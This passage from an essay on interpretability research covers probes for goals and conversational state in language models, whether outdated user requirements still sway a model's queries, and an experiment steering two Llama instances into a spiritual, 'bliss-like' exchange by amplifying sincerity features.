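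The causal test gave a mixed result. The researchers replaced activations with those from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place. Replacing one layer at the tokens from which the probes had decoded the map had no effect. The model's choice changed only when they replaced every layer, either at the tokens that described the grid or at the last token before the move. Replacing every layer at the grid tokens is almost the same as editing the grid in the prompt, so it hardly isolates an internal map. The study therefore found good candidates for the first two items on the list, but it hasn't shown that the model subtracts one from the other or that the decoded map guides its moves.

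Habits also interfered with the goal. When the grid contained a useless key, the model picked it up in 17% of runs. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from games that keys lead to progress. A model can have both a target and a competing habit, and finding the target with a probe doesn't show which of them will determine the next move.

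### Old values that stay in the conversation

In the grid, the prompt always described the current position, but in a conversation people change their minds, and the model has to work out which of their statements still apply. *Lost with a Map* examined this with requests for restaurants, hotels and other services. Each requirement, such as a price range or a day, is a target that the model's database query has to meet.

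Just before a model wrote its query, a linear probe could identify fairly well which kinds of requirement were active, such as a price range, but seldom their values. Three turns after the user had mentioned a value, the probe identified it in 96–99% of cases from the activations at the original mention, but in only 18–31% from those just before the query. The latter figure rose to 62–94% once the experimenters had written the requirement's name into the query. The model apparently looks up the value only when it is about to use it.

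When the user changed a value, both the old and the new one remained readable from the activations where the user had written them. A probe at the point of decision identified the current value with only 51–59% accuracy on controlled pairs, where chance was 50%. Yet some of the larger models chose the right value in 76–82% of the cases that the probe got wrong. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information. Likewise, failing to find a target for a mood is weak evidence that the model has none.

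The experimenters tested whether the old value still had an effect by preventing the model from attending to it. They built pairs of dialogues with the same value in the same place, where only a later remark determined whether it still applied. Hiding the value lowered its log-odds against the alternative by 14.7 on average when it was current, and by 6.3 when the user had replaced it. The user's change clearly weakened the old value's influence, but more than 40% of it remained. In dialogues where a model was about to use an outdated value, hiding the old mention corrected 17 of 28 errors by Qwen-7B and 47 of 121 by Llama-8B. Hiding unrelated text corrected only 7–11% of errors.

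So a model carries a conversational state as a collection of earlier statements that it reweighs each time, rather than as a single entry that it overwrites. If the garden conversation becomes calm again, the insult may still influence the replies but be outweighed by something else. A probe for the target should also read the activations where the target entered the conversation, such as in a system prompt, and when the model chooses its tone.

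The models didn't always use the information they had. In one group of errors, Qwen-7B left out a requirement even though the probe showed it as active and the model did not favour a wrong value for it. Writing the name of the missing requirement into the query fixed 93% of these errors. The state and the target were both available, but the model had not corrected the mismatch between the query and the user's request.

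As with capping, the researchers supplied the correction from outside the model. Their software compared the query with the probe's reading of the active requirements, then edited the query, taking any missing values from the user's words. Across five models, the share of exactly correct queries rose from 32% to 62%, and the share of completed tasks from 27% to 37%. The probe's reading was accurate enough to improve the queries, yet the models did not make these corrections themselves.

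### Bringing about a bliss-like exchange

Cameron Berg, with Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street of Google, used internal features to induce a state like the one Claude Opus 4 reached by itself. Two instances of Llama-3.3-70B, left to talk freely, have an ordinary conversation. When the researchers amplified a group of features related to honesty, particularly sincerity, the instances moved into the kind of spiritual exchange seen in Claude. Amplifying features for flattery or agreeableness did not have this effect. The paper was still forthcoming in the second half of 2026, so there are no published figures for how many conversations they ran or how often the exchange appeared.

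If the result holds up, it counts against the idea that the bliss conversations are only mutual flattery. It is weaker evidence about sincerity, because steering with a feature may not do what the feature's label suggests. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) tried to use a direction that supposedly made models claim to be conscious, but checks showed that it made them more likely to affirm any attribute of themselves. Tests that asked only about mental attributes would not have revealed this. Steering with sincerity features might similarly have a broader effect, such as suppressing the model's usual disclaimers.

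They might also move Llama away from its usual persona. Lu and colleagues found that strong steering away from the Assistant end made the same model write mystical, poetic prose. Measuring the position on the Assistant Axis during the bliss-like exchanges would show whether they are a distinct state or one of many states a model can reach after leaving that persona. A further check would be to cap the axis while amplifying sincerity, which should make the exchanges disappear if they depend on leaving the persona.

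Inducing a state by steering is not evidence that the model actively maintains it, because the researchers are producing the state themselves. The two instances' behavior after the steering stops is more relevant. If they return to ordinary conversation, the state depended on the steering. If they stay in the state, the spiritual text already in the transcript may be enough to keep them there. Distinguishing that from active maintenance would require changing the partner and banning the usual expressions, as suggested earlier.
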